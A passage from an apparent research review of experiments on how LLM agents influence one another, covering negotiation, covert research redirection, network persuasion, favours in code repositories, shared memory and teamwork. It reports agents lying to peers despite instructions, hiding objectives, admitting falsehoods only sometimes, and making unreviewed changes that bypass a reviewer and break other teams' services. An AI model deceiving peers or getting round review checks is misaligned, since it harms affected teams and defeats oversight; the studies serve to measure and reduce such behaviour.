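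It is unclear how much of this came from persuasion. In all 2,062 runs that ended without a deal, A insisted on its preferred slot to the end, as its instructions encouraged. A stubborn assistant that offered no arguments might have won some of the same slots and caused some of the same breakdowns, but the experiment has no such condition. The comparison between persuasion and deception is cleaner, because A had instructions to hold out in both conditions. Permission to lie raised the share of preferred slots by 33 percentage points and cut the share of failed negotiations by more than half.

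B could not check what A said about its principal's calendar. An assistant that gives up a booked hour because the other side claims to have no alternative may be reasoning well from a false premise. A way to verify the claim would help B more than better reasoning would.

The coercion figures aren't directly comparable with the others. The experimenters mistakenly stopped these negotiations after 8 messages instead of 12, and all the failed ones were still open, so some might have ended in a deal with more time. The instructions also prohibited A from conceding its slot or arguing the substance, which explains why so few runs ended in a compromise.

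### Redirecting a colleague's research

In Smith and colleagues' other peer setting, two research agents, A and B, work on weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem of how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They share a workspace, a leaderboard and a forum, and take turns for up to 16 sessions. They can't message each other directly, so A can influence B only through the findings it shares and how it presents them.

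In the baseline, agent A pursues its assigned research direction in good faith. In the persuasion runs, A keeps that direction as a cover story but also has a hidden objective, which is to make agent B abandon its own direction for another that A promotes. A is not allowed to invent results. In one scenario, B starts with a promising but uncertain result from a method for correcting noisy labels, and A has to make that result seem too weak to pursue. Some versions of the prompt give A only the goal, while others add a short list of rhetorical tactics.

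Afterwards, GPT-4.1 mini read B's record and scored how far B had moved towards the direction A was promoting, from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a change of direction. Across all pairings, the hidden objective made such changes more common by 21 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to redirect a copy of itself, the increase was over 62 points, from a baseline of about 4%. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 12 of 23 pairings, and significantly negative in none.

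The results depended heavily on which model was the influencer. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast produced large increases with at least two of the three targets, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced small or undetectable ones. Longer runs also seem to make influence more likely. In a pilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the influencer and GPT-5.4 mini as the target, the target changed direction in 20% of the 15 runs with 8 sessions and 64% of the 207 runs with 16 sessions.

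A good researcher should change direction when a colleague's results justify it. The baseline accounts for this, because B could also read an honest colleague's findings there. The extra changes must therefore come from what A did to pursue its hidden objective, such as selecting or framing results. But in one of the three scenarios, B starts on open exploration, so it gives up little by following A. The grader is also less well tested here than in Smith and colleagues' other experiments, because their check with human annotators didn't include the research forum.

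### The effect of an instruction and the effect of an attempt

Smith and colleagues also built three settings in which B is a reviewer that should reject A's request. In these settings, all three instructions raised the approval rate, and deception raised it the most. Smith and colleagues report two estimates for each instruction. One compares all instructed runs with the baseline runs. The other keeps only instructed runs in which A attempted the assigned method and broke no other rule, and compares them with baseline runs in which A attempted no influence.

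Telling an agent to influence another can have a different overall effect from the increase in runs where it tries, because the agent may refuse. Suppose a scheduling assistant told to use threats refuses in half its runs. It gets its preferred slot in 30% of the runs in which it threatens and 10% of those in which it refuses. An assistant without the instruction also gets it in 10%. The instruction raises the overall rate from 10% to 20%, or 10 points, while the increase among runs with a threat is 20 points.

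The estimate over all runs describes what happens when someone deploys an agent with that instruction, and it combines the agent's ability to influence with its willingness to try. The estimate for attempts is meant to isolate ability, but it is weaker evidence of causation because the agent, not the experimenter, determines which runs contain an attempt. If agents threaten mainly when the other side already seems likely to give way, this estimate will overstate the effect of threats.

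| Instruction, reviewer settings | Increase in approvals, all runs | Increase in approvals, attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 17.7 points |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 35.5 points |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 15.0 points |

The gap is widest for coercion, largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs. A further analysis uses every run and essentially divides the instruction's effect by the increase in attempts it caused. This gives 9.5 points for coercion, compared with 13.1 for the filtered method on all eligible runs, so filtering probably overstates coercion's effect. In scheduling, the coercion instruction changed A's score by about +0.05 in an unfiltered sample and −0.06 among the filtered attempts, though neither figure remains significant after correction for multiple tests.

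Both estimates for the reviewer settings also include the effect of asking B again, because baseline runs stopped at B's first decision but influence runs continued after a rejection. As Hao and colleagues found with quiz questions, models often change an answer merely because they have to reconsider it.

In these results, "persuasion" means that A was instructed to persuade. The prompt forbade A to invent facts, but 57% of the persuasion transcripts in the reviewer settings contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% at baseline. Transcripts with a false claim accounted for 62% of the approvals under that instruction. The estimate over all runs therefore measures the effect of telling an agent to persuade, including any falsehoods it adds, not the effect of honest argument.

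The estimate for attempts is almost as large even though it excludes runs with false claims, which suggests that persuasion can work without them. But it includes only 37% of the persuasion runs, and those may differ from the rest in other ways. When questioned afterwards, A acknowledged making false statements in only about a third of the persuasion transcripts that contained one. Some of the false statements in the other transcripts may have been honest mistakes.

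Smith and colleagues define the methods by what changes inside the target's decision-making, but they classify runs by what A was told and what it wrote. They don't measure B's preferences or beliefs before and after. The research forum comes closer to testing persuasion as they define it, since they report that fabrication was rare there, although A still concealed its purpose.

### One or two persuaders in a network

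In a larger group, a claim can reach an agent through peers that have no instruction to persuade anyone. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, a preprint from August 2026, simulates this with four models, five graphs and 55 policy statements. The graphs come from Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts and leave out the users' identities and posts. One persuader argues for a statement in all 4,400 runs, and in half of them a second persuader argues against it.

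Over ten rounds, the other agents read a limited feed and can post, comment, repost, like or follow. After each round, every agent answers a seven-option question about the statement. The experimenters read the probabilities p₁ to p₇ that the model assigns to the options and compute its stance as

b = Σ pₖ (k − 1)/6, summed over options k = 1 to 7.

The stance score runs from 0 for full disagreement to 1 for full agreement. An agent that splits its probability evenly between the fifth and sixth options has a stance of 0.75. The score can show small changes in stance that a single chosen answer would hide.

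A lone persuader generally drew the agents towards its side. With two competing persuaders, the average stance ended much closer to the one the model gives with no feed, persona or network, but individual agents were less steady. With GPT-4o, 57.8% of agents under two persuaders started neutral and swung back and forth, which was the most common path and about three times the share with one persuader. An average near the middle could therefore hide a lot of influence in both directions.

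The team also estimated how much each exposure moved an agent in the next round. With two persuaders, reading a post directly from either one was associated with a small shift towards its author in all four models. Over a whole run, these shifts totalled 0.16 to 0.26 towards the persuader in favour and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the one against. Posts passed on by an ordinary agent were associated with smaller shifts. The association was significant in all four models for relays of the opposing persuader's position, with a total shift of 0.015 to 0.053, and in two models for relays of the supporting position.

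With a single persuader, however, the number of posts an agent had read barely predicted how far its stance moved, even though the group as a whole moved. This makes it harder to attribute the change to the posts. The main set of runs has no condition without a persuader, so something else the agents shared could have caused some of the change. One possibility is a feedback loop in the experiment, because each agent's instructions include a persona based on its current stance, and a shift in one round can become part of its instructions in the next.

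The assigned starting stances also depended on each agent's position in the graph, so the effects of opinion and position are hard to separate. In the one dense graph, fewer agents moved towards a lone persuader than in the sparser graphs (22% to 52%, compared with 69% to 83%), but with two persuaders, more moved towards the supporting one. This reversal appeared in all four models, but testing one dense graph isn't enough to establish that density caused it.

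The agents rarely mentioned that their stance had changed. By the second and third rounds, 94% of their messages used a rhetorical approach that a persuader had used earlier, but only 0.18% announced a reversal and 12.4% a softening. In Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' debates, agents agreed publicly but privately kept their position. Here, the agents' measured positions moved, usually without their saying so. Message logs can therefore hide a change in stance or suggest one that didn't happen, so the team recommends also recording who saw what and measuring stances repeatedly.

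### A prisoner who wants something from a guard

The agents in the scheduling and forum experiments had equal standing, but *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) gives the influencer the weaker role. The setup is based on the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners. A prisoner agent tries to persuade a guard agent, which has to maintain order and control, to either give it an extra hour in the yard or let it escape. The guard sends ten messages and the prisoner nine, and human annotators judge whether the prisoner achieved its goal.

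The study first covered 2,000 conversations with five models. The published version of *I Want to Break Free!* added GPT-4.1, for a total of 2,400. Failed conversations reduced the number available for analysis to 1,600, according to *Persuasion and Anti-social Ability of LLMs*, a summary of the later version. In the first version, 73% of Mixtral's conversations and 91% of Mistral's failed, in some cases because the agents switched roles. The other three models gave these results:

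| Model | Prisoner got yard time | Prisoner escaped | Prisoner never tried to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 65.3% | 3.4% | 90.9% |
| Command R | 50.5% | 5.0% | 68.1% |
| Orca 2 | 23.0% | 6.5% | 47.9% |

The escape figures also show that an instruction doesn't always lead to an attempt. Llama 3 has the lowest escape rate of the three, at 3.4%. But if the percentages for attempts and escapes refer to the same conversations, its prisoners succeeded in more than a third of the cases in which they tried, compared with about one in six for Command R and one in eight for Orca 2. The 3.4% therefore doesn't show that Llama 3's guards nearly always resist, although very few conversations included an attempt, and the prisoners that tried may have had more lenient guards.

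Granting yard time is also weaker evidence that a guard has lost autonomy than helping a prisoner escape would be. A guard can grant an extra hour in the yard and still maintain order, so agreeing may be part of doing its job well, whereas helping with an escape contradicts its assignment. The study has no condition in which the prisoner wants nothing, so we can't tell how often a guard would have offered the hour anyway.

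The guard's assigned personality (abusive, respectful or unspecified) strongly affected whether the prisoner succeeded. Prisoners that won yard time usually did so within their first three messages (87% of them with Llama 3 and 84% with Command R). In the research forum, influence seemed to build up over many sessions. There, a researcher had to keep working in the new direction, not just agree once as a guard does.

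### Whether influenceability is a trait of the model

A developer choosing a model for a team might want to know how easily its peers can sway it. The scheduling results at first seem to support a ranking. These are the shares of runs in which each target gave A its preferred slot:

| Target | A told to persuade | A told to deceive | A told to coerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 53% | 13% |
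| Gemma 4 31B | 47% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 84% | 73% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to move under every instruction. Under persuasion it offered a compromise in 94% of runs, and 62% of its negotiations failed because A wouldn't accept a compromise. This resistance didn't carry over to the research forum, where a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 redirected it in about two-thirds of runs. GPT-5.4 mini changed direction about as often when its peer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the large gap between the two targets disappeared.

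The difference between the settings may come from how easily an agent can see the drawback of giving way. In scheduling, B's calendar shows that A's preferred slot is already booked, so the drawback is clear. In the forum, a new direction can look like progress on the same problem. An agent that defends its principal's stated interest well may still be easy to influence when nobody has told it what to defend.

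An agent's behaviour also depends on its counterpart, as the experiments on echoing and conversational habits found. In the forum, where Grok 4.1 Fast replaced Gemma as the third target, the targets changed direction often with some influencers and hardly at all with others. Smith and colleagues conclude that capability levels don't transfer reliably between counterparts and settings, and recommend testing agents in an environment that resembles the intended deployment.

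The scheduling table shows recurring differences between models, so influenceability isn't arbitrary. But a single score would leave out too much. In Abel and colleagues' theory, an agent's plasticity has a value only relative to a set of environments. Similarly, a useful report on influenceability would state which peers an agent faced, what methods they used and what the agent had to protect.

### Agents that nobody told to influence anyone

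An experiment with an instructed persuader shows how one agent can influence another, but not how often agents do this unprompted. Smith and colleagues explicitly exclude unintentional influence from their study, but their baseline runs contain some evidence about it.

When A had no hidden objective in the research forum, B still moved to the direction that A would otherwise have promoted in 0% to 16% of runs, depending on the pair. Some of these changes may have been B's own idea, since the experiment had no runs in which B worked alone. In the scheduling baseline, A won its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs overall. But Grok 4.20 averaged a score of 0.625 against GPT-5.4 mini, which is possible only if it won that slot in at least a quarter of those runs. Both agents were told to negotiate fairly, so one-sided outcomes can occur even when neither agent is instructed to seek them.

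In the persuasion runs, A made false claims even though its instructions ruled them out. A goal that depends on another agent's consent may therefore be enough to produce some deception, but the evidence is limited because the same prompts told A to do whatever it took to get approval. The refusals are evidence against unprompted threats, since a model that declines to threaten a peer when told to is unlikely to start doing so on its own.

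The network experiment suggests that agents can also spread influence less deliberately, by reposting or rephrasing a persuader's position. But that persuader was instructed to persuade, and the experiment measured only associations. How practices spread among live agents without such a persuader is a separate question. To test unprompted influence directly, an experimenter could give agent A a task that agent B's help would make easier, without telling A how to get that help, and compare B's work with its work in runs where A doesn't need help.

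## Experiments with shared work, in which agents extend one another's reach

In shared work, one agent often has something that another lacks, such as a piece of information or permission to change a file. To measure reach directly, experimenters can give an agent a task it can't finish alone and place other agents in the same environment. They then record whether the task gets done, which agent did the decisive part, and whether the system's rules provided for it.

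### Favours that bypass a reviewer

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave one agent, the requester, tasks that depended on another agent, the owner, without telling the owner to help. The two worked in one code repository, and each earned points only for its own tasks. The requester always needed a change to a file that the owner controlled. The platform stopped the requester from editing that file, and the instructions told it to send the change to a reviewer, a script that approved only harmless changes. After two tasks, the reviewer stopped answering for the next ten.

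The owner can still edit the file, because its permissions cover everything it owns, not just what its current task needs. Choudhury and colleagues call it a favour when the owner makes the requester's change without review. The owner earns no points for a favour and can't expect one in return, since the roles stay fixed throughout a run.

Some teams in the FavorBench benchmark use the shared files but have no agent in the conversation. In half of the ten tasks, the obvious change would break one of these absent teams' services, although a safe alternative exists. In one of these tasks, the requester's service needs to handle 1,000 records at a time, but a shared setting limits every service to 100. Raising the shared limit would affect every service, so the safe change is to add a separate limit for the requester's service.

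Across 4,000 tasks with four models, owners did favours in 46.9% of tasks and at least once in 58.8% of runs. Of the favours on trap tasks, 43.7% broke an absent team's service. The rates depended on the model and on the two reviewed tasks at the start of each run. In half of the runs, these two tasks were harmless. In the other half, they were traps, and the reviewer rejected harmful changes.

| Model | Favours after a harmless start | Favours after a start with traps | Harmful share after a harmless start | Harmful share after a start with traps |
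|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.2% | 67.2% | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 41.8% | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.2% | 34.0% | 75.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The harmful share is the share of favours on trap tasks that broke something. Two early tasks with traps cut this share by a quarter to a half for the three models that did much harm, even though the reviewer was no longer there to reject anything.

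Requesters depended on these favours for almost all of their reach, passing their tests without one in only 12 of the 4,000 tasks. Owners volunteered just over half of the favours, acting on requests they saw in the shared channel that were not addressed to them. Owners openly refused in only 1.4% of tasks.

It is less clear that the owners lost autonomy. They took on a goal that brought them nothing, which Castelfranchi's double filter would have blocked, but they did so in addition to their own work. In a further test with GPT-6 Luna, cutting the owner's allowance from 15 turns per task to 8 reduced favours from 86% of tasks to 43%. With 4 turns, favours stopped, while owners still passed 98% of their own tests. When the instructions told owners to help, favours returned to 87% with the same 4 turns. Four turns were therefore enough for both jobs, and the owners had been putting their own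 work first. The parties that lost control were the reviewer, whose approval no longer mattered, and the absent teams.

### Rules for the requester and rules for the helper

Choudhury and colleagues then changed the instructions and the channel, again with GPT-6 Luna and with 20 runs per condition.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Tasks the requester completed | Harmful share of favours on traps |
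|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86% | 86% | 44.7% |
| Ask only the reviewer for changes | 61% | 61% | 44.4% |
| Make only changes your own task needs | 0% | 0% | no favours |
| No shared channel | 20% | 20% | 33.3% |

When agents were told to ask only the reviewer, no requester approached an owner directly, but owners read the requests in the shared channel and carried them out anyway. The own-task rule worked much better. It told agents not to make, approve or agree to any change that their own task didn't need, even if another engineer asked. Because this rule almost explicitly forbids the behaviour, the result is stronger evidence that the model obeys a clear prohibition than that a general norm is enough.

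Under the rule, owners completed all of their own tasks, but requesters completed none, because nobody was left who could make the change. A working reviewer was a better remedy. In a separate test of 100 tasks in which the reviewer answered throughout, there were no favours and requesters passed 93% of their tests.

Without the shared channel, agents could still send direct messages, but only the named recipients received them. Owners no longer saw requests meant for the reviewer, so volunteered favours disappeared, and every remaining favour followed a direct request. A third of those on trap tasks still did harm, though with fewer than 40 favours in the sample, the difference from 44.7% may be chance. Total harm fell much further, from about 38 to about 7 harmful favours per 100 traps, assuming favours were equally common on trap tasks and other tasks.

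The channel determined whether an owner learned that someone needed help, but whether the help did damage depended on how the owner made the change. Telling agents about the consequences of their changes could make that help safer. On a set of tasks that were all traps, Choudhury and colleagues gave agents the results of the absent teams' tests after each task. The harmful share fell from 43.9% to 25.5%, and to 20.7% when agents were also told exactly which edit was responsible. Favours became slightly more common. A points penalty for harm reduced the harmful share about as much, to 24.1%, but also made owners less willing to help.

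In a second benchmark, which uses real open-source repositories, favours occurred in 69.8% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the least forthcoming of the four models on FavorBench, did the most favours there, in 89% of tasks. An owner in that benchmark could approve the requester's pending change with a single command, which may have made helping easier. The benchmark included no absent teams, so nobody knows whether Claude's favours would have stayed harmless. As in the experiments on persuasion, a model's ranking in one setting poorly predicted its ranking in another.

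### A store that nobody described as shared

Unlike the agents in FavorBench, those in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) did not even know about each other. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents turned a package cache into a message board, prompted the experiment.

Each run has four agents. Each agent is told that its workspace has a store where it can save, list and read short entries, so that it needn't repeat intermediate work. It isn't told that there are other agents or that all four use the same store. Two of the agents each have half of one calculation. In one run, an agent had to compute C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838, and report C_A times C_B. Its partner had to compute C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and report the same product. Neither had the other's number. One saved 39 under the name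 C_A and the other saved 34 under C_B. Both then listed the store again, read the value they lacked, and submitted 1,326.

The other two agents had small problems they could solve alone. Their entries cluttered the store, so a listing never showed only the partner's value.

The team ran this experiment with nine models. A second researcher then rebuilt the environment from a written protocol, without seeing the original code or results. When a listing showed an agent an entry written by another agent, it nearly always opened such an entry (213 of 215 runs in the original and 280 of 286 in the replication).

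These counts include entries by any of the other three agents, not only the partner's half of the calculation. In the run with the digit sums, one of the agents with its own small problem saved its answer, 52, and another agent then saved 77 under the same name. When the first agent read its entry back, it found 77, noted that this was incorrect, and submitted 52. The team also counts this accident as a read across agents.

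The models differed far more in whether they wrote to the store than in whether they used what was in it. In the original runs, the partners wrote to the store in 50 of 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and none of 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. But when the experimenters put the partner's value in the store beforehand, all three models read and used it almost every time. A developer who had tested only the empty store might have concluded that Gemini agents would not use a shared store at all.

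### Access, influence and intent

Abrahamsson and colleagues distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse when reading a log of such a run. Access means an agent read another's entry. Influence means the entry changed what the reader did. Intent means the writer meant someone else to read it.

A count of reads establishes access. To test influence, the team gave each agent a private store with exactly the same instructions and commands, which makes a clean baseline run. They also removed one clause from the instructions, "check your workspace again before submitting". For GPT-6 Astra, these were the results out of 50 runs, with the original figure first and the replication second:

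| Store | Clause about checking again | Runs with a read across agents | Runs in which both partners were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | included | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Shared | removed | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Private | included | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Private | removed | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The partners never solved the task with a private store, so the shared entries did influence the answers. The clause reads like ordinary advice about careful work, but it was enough to determine whether the exchange happened, because it affected when the partners checked the store. Every partner listed the store at the start, when it was empty. With the clause, nearly all of them looked again after their partner had written to it, but none did without the clause.

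The evidence on intent is weaker. Comparing private and shared stores reveals little, because the agents couldn't tell them apart and one that hoped for a reader would have written equally often to both. Abrahamsson and colleagues nevertheless count GPT-6 Astra's equal use of the two stores against the idea that it wrote for a reader. Their search of the agents' recorded reasoning is more informative. Of 381 partners that read another agent's entry in the original main runs, only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process. The rest treated C_A as a variable that ought to be in the workspace. The search can't rule out intent that an agent never put into words.

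Each partner's reach grew, because it could now do a task that it could not do before. Its autonomy seems intact, since it pursued its own assignment throughout and took no instructions. But the partners had no way to check the half they were missing, whereas the agent that found 77 could reject that value because it could work out its own answer. An incorrect C_B would have led to an incorrect product. The experimenters didn't plant false values to see how often that happens.

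The replication also shows how much these rates depend on small technical choices. GPT-5.4 mini read across agents in 26 of 49 valid runs in the original and 7 of 28 in the replication. In an earlier version with the second researcher's own wording, all 50 runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 were thrown out because the model often wrote a sentence before its command and the program accepted only the command. Once the program ignored the extra sentence, none of the model's runs were thrown out. All four agents in a run used the same model, so the results may not carry over to mixed groups.

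### Withholding help that costs nothing

Agents don't always share so readily, even when instructed to. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simulated company and told each to maximise the company's total revenue and cooperate with the others. The agents held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two open tasks, each task needed four particular pieces, and a public directory listed who held what. Agents could ask for pieces without penalty, and they lost nothing by sending them because they kept their own copies.

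An agent here can complete almost no tasks on its own. If the pieces are spread evenly, an agent starts with ten of them, and the chance that a random task needs only those ten is about 1 in 18,700. Yet the best policy is simple. Each agent asks every holder for the pieces it lacks, sends whatever others ask for, and submits a task as soon as it is complete. A program that followed this policy finished 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

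OpenAI's o3 finished 34 tasks, or 17% of that ceiling, while the smaller o3-mini finished 103, or 50%. A low score could mean that agents were unwilling to send information, or that they were bad at asking for it and submitting their work. To separate these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the system asks for every missing piece and the agents decide what to send. With automatic answers, the system truthfully fulfils every request and the agents decide what to ask for. Agents submit their own tasks in both cases.

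| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The results for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were nearly opposite. When the system answered requests on behalf of o3's agents, they reached 95% of the ceiling, so they were able to ask for information and submit. They did not improve when the system asked on their behalf, because they were still failing to send information. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents sent information readily but asked for too little or submitted too late, and they improved only when the system asked on their behalf.

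Other evidence supports this conclusion about o3. Its private notes contained words about withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first in 39% of cases, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the environment has no market. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed, to 100. Explaining the best policy in the instructions helped less, raising the total to 63.

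Yadav and colleagues also diagnose o3-mini as unwilling to send pieces, but its figures don't fit. If unwillingness were the only problem, automatic requests should have left its score about the same, but the score fell from 50% to 17%. Without automation, o3-mini had answered about 95% of requests, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. Automatic requests also made it worse at submitting finished work. When it held all four pieces, it submitted 95% of tasks without automation and only 61% with automatic requests. The system sends a request to every holder of every missing piece in every round, and the agents may have struggled with the volume. Automating the requests therefore doesn't isolate willingness as cleanly as intended. The result from automatic answers is more trustworthy, because an agent that reaches 95% under them must be able to ask and submit.

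The evidence is also weak for the title's suggestion that capable models cooperate less. Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could be clearly positive or clearly negative. It is safer to conclude that a model that ranks higher in general capability isn't necessarily a better teammate.

This seems to contradict FavorBench, where owners helped without being told to, whereas o3 withheld help even when told to give it. The models come from different generations, which may fully explain the difference, but the situations also differ. An owner in FavorBench needs nothing from the requester and so has nothing to bargain for, while every agent in the simulated company needs something from the others. The display of each agent's revenue might also have encouraged rivalry, but hiding it raised o3's total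 only from 34 to 42 tasks, which is within the statistical error.

o3's withholding reduced its peers' reach. This should not count as a gain in autonomy, because o3 ignored its peers but also failed to act on its own instructions, which were to raise everyone's revenue.

### An appointed leader

Nobody was in charge of the simulated company. *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that tested what happens when a team has a leader. Teams of three agents did chores in a simulated home, such as finding chocolate, juice and wine for afternoon tea and bringing them to a table. Before each step, the agents could message one teammate or all of them. A single sentence in the instructions made one agent the leader.

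Teams without a leader repeated themselves and interrupted one another. Their agents used about half of their messages to try to steer others and under 10% to ask for guidance. When a team had an appointed leader, orders made up more than 60% of the leader's messages, and the other agents gave fewer orders and shared more information than agents in leaderless teams. The figures for steering and orders also count corrections and requests for help, and GPT-4 classified the messages after its sorting was checked on only 20 messages.

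The leader's reach grew because it could get things done in rooms it never entered. The followers gave up some choice over what to do next, but following the leader was now part of their assignment, just as obeying the planner was part of the coder's assignment because its developer required it. A comparison of teams with and without a leader therefore measures the combined effect of the changed assignment and the messages that result from it.

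Teams of GPT-3.5-turbo agents finished about 10% sooner with a leader. GPT-4 teams finished about 5% sooner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 agents were faster when they elected a leader every nine steps or so than when they had a fixed leader, but they also sent many more messages. They often voted for someone else, and Guo and colleagues usually couldn't tell whether they had good reasons for their votes.

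Guo and colleagues also tried giving the followers back some judgement by telling them they could correct the leader's mistakes. GPT-4 teams then finished somewhat sooner and GPT-3.5-turbo teams somewhat later, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both models are far less capable than those of 2026, so the experiment's method is more useful than its measurements.

### Agents that choose their own roles

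Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, returned to the question with newer models and much larger groups. The study reports more than 25,000 task runs, although the three series it lists add up to 20,810, with eight models, eight ways of organising the work and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks are business problems such as planning a security migration, and a separate model scores each solution from 0.25 to 1. Dochkina gives detailed results for four of the eight arrangements:

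| Arrangement | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees before it works | Quality, 8 GPT-4.1 mini agents | Quality, 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | one agent chooses for all | the role it has to fill | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | each agent, in a fixed order | the finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | each agent, after all have announced a plan | the others' plans | 0.510 | not reported |
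| Shared | each agent, all at the same time | roles from past tasks | 0.503 | not reported |

The Sequential arrangement beat the Coordinator by 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. In the smaller test with GPT-4.1 mini, it beat the Shared arrangement by 44%.

Dochkina's explanation is that agents do best with a little outside structure and free choice of role. But free choice can't explain the difference by itself, because agents also choose their own roles under Broadcast and Shared, which came last. Only Sequential agents see finished work before they start. None of the four arrangements shows agents finished work and also assigns their roles, so we can't tell from this comparison how much free choice adds. Agents may mainly need to know what their teammates have already done, as the owners in FavorBench did when they read the shared channel.

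Weaker models seem to need fixed roles more. In another comparison with eight agents, letting agents choose their roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% over fixed roles and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. Dochkina infers that self-organisation backfires below a threshold of capability. But GLM-5 is one of the three models that did better under the Sequential arrangement than under a coordinator, so whether it is capable enough to organise itself apparently depends on what the agents can see.

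The arrangements distribute influence differently. A coordinator's plan shapes every other agent's work, so the coordinator has the most reach and its errors spread furthest. In a fixed order, influence within a task runs only from earlier agents to later ones. In information-theoretic terms, the first agent has no plasticity toward its teammates, because it can't respond to their work, and the last has no empowerment over them, because it can't affect their work, at least until the next task. Dochkina doesn't alter the earlier agents' work to see how the later ones respond, so the scores don't show whether the later agents use their own judgement or just follow the earlier ones.

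Agents in these groups could also decide to sit a task out. In a scaling test on simple tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, about 45% of the agents in groups of 256 did so, and solution quality was practically the same as with 64 agents (0.967 and 0.964). The agents that sat out were completely free to make that choice, but it left them with no effect on the result.

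## Why the shifts lead to behaviour nobody planned

Suppose the planner on the shop's website is wrong about the missing index and writes its diagnosis in the shared notes. The coder reads the notes, adds an index and records that it has fixed the problem. The release agent reads both entries and applies the change. When the planner next opens the notes, it sees that two other agents have acted on its diagnosis, which looks like confirmation, although neither checked it. No agent broke a rule, but the shop's live database now has an index that nobody needed.

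In this loop, a peer's text enters an agent's context, the model treats it as an instruction or evidence, and the agent's next action changes. The group then sees the result of that action, which seems to support the original text. The text enters the context by design, so only the later steps need evidence. Researchers have tested those steps separately, mostly with scripted peers and small open-weight models.

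### The same words in a different place

Developers want a model to obey some text and treat the rest only as information. To test how well a model distinguishes between sources, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, put the same text in different ones. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy, all of which it could answer alone with more than 80% confidence. Three other models had written arguments for the same wrong answer, which appeared in the user's turn, in the model's own earlier turns, or as tool output. A second set of arguments was deliberately weak, almost nonsensical. The table gives the share of questions on which Llama changed its right answer.

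| Where the peers' text appeared | Persuasive arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 75.75% | 30.25% |
| Model's own earlier turns | 97.75% | 93.0% |
| Tool output | 98.0% | 99.75% |

Weak arguments worked much less well than persuasive ones when placed in the user's turn, but just as well when presented as tool output. This doesn't quite fit the idea that models mistake information for orders, because a model has less reason to treat tool output as an order than anything a user writes. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest instead that the channel changes how much evidence the model needs before it accepts a claim.

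Only the position of the text changed, so this is strong evidence that position matters for this model. It is weaker evidence about the agents of 2026, because the main results come from a single model with 8 billion parameters and the prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", which left no room for reasoning. That restriction could matter, since *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports that step-by-step reasoning suppresses most of the effects of the peers' identity.

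Agents also yield when their prompts contain nothing they could mistake for an order. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with a dissenting private belief joined group conversations. Their prompts normally included a goal of fitting in and a statement that the others seemed supportive. Across eight models, removing the statement lowered conformity by only 3.2 percentage points on average, and removing the goal lowered it by about 14. Agents still conformed when the experimenters removed both, leaving only the private belief and the conversation. Failing to separate instructions from information reliably therefore makes agents easier to sway, but it doesn't fully explain why they conform.

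### Agreeableness and training

Models' tendency to yield to peer pressure must come at least partly from their original training on text. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the finished versions in four model families under several kinds of peer pressure. The base model yielded at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. If models learned to agree during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward outputs that people prefer, as a popular explanation holds, the base model should have yielded less often. Later training seems to reduce the tendency a little. The comparison doesn't show what in the original text is responsible.

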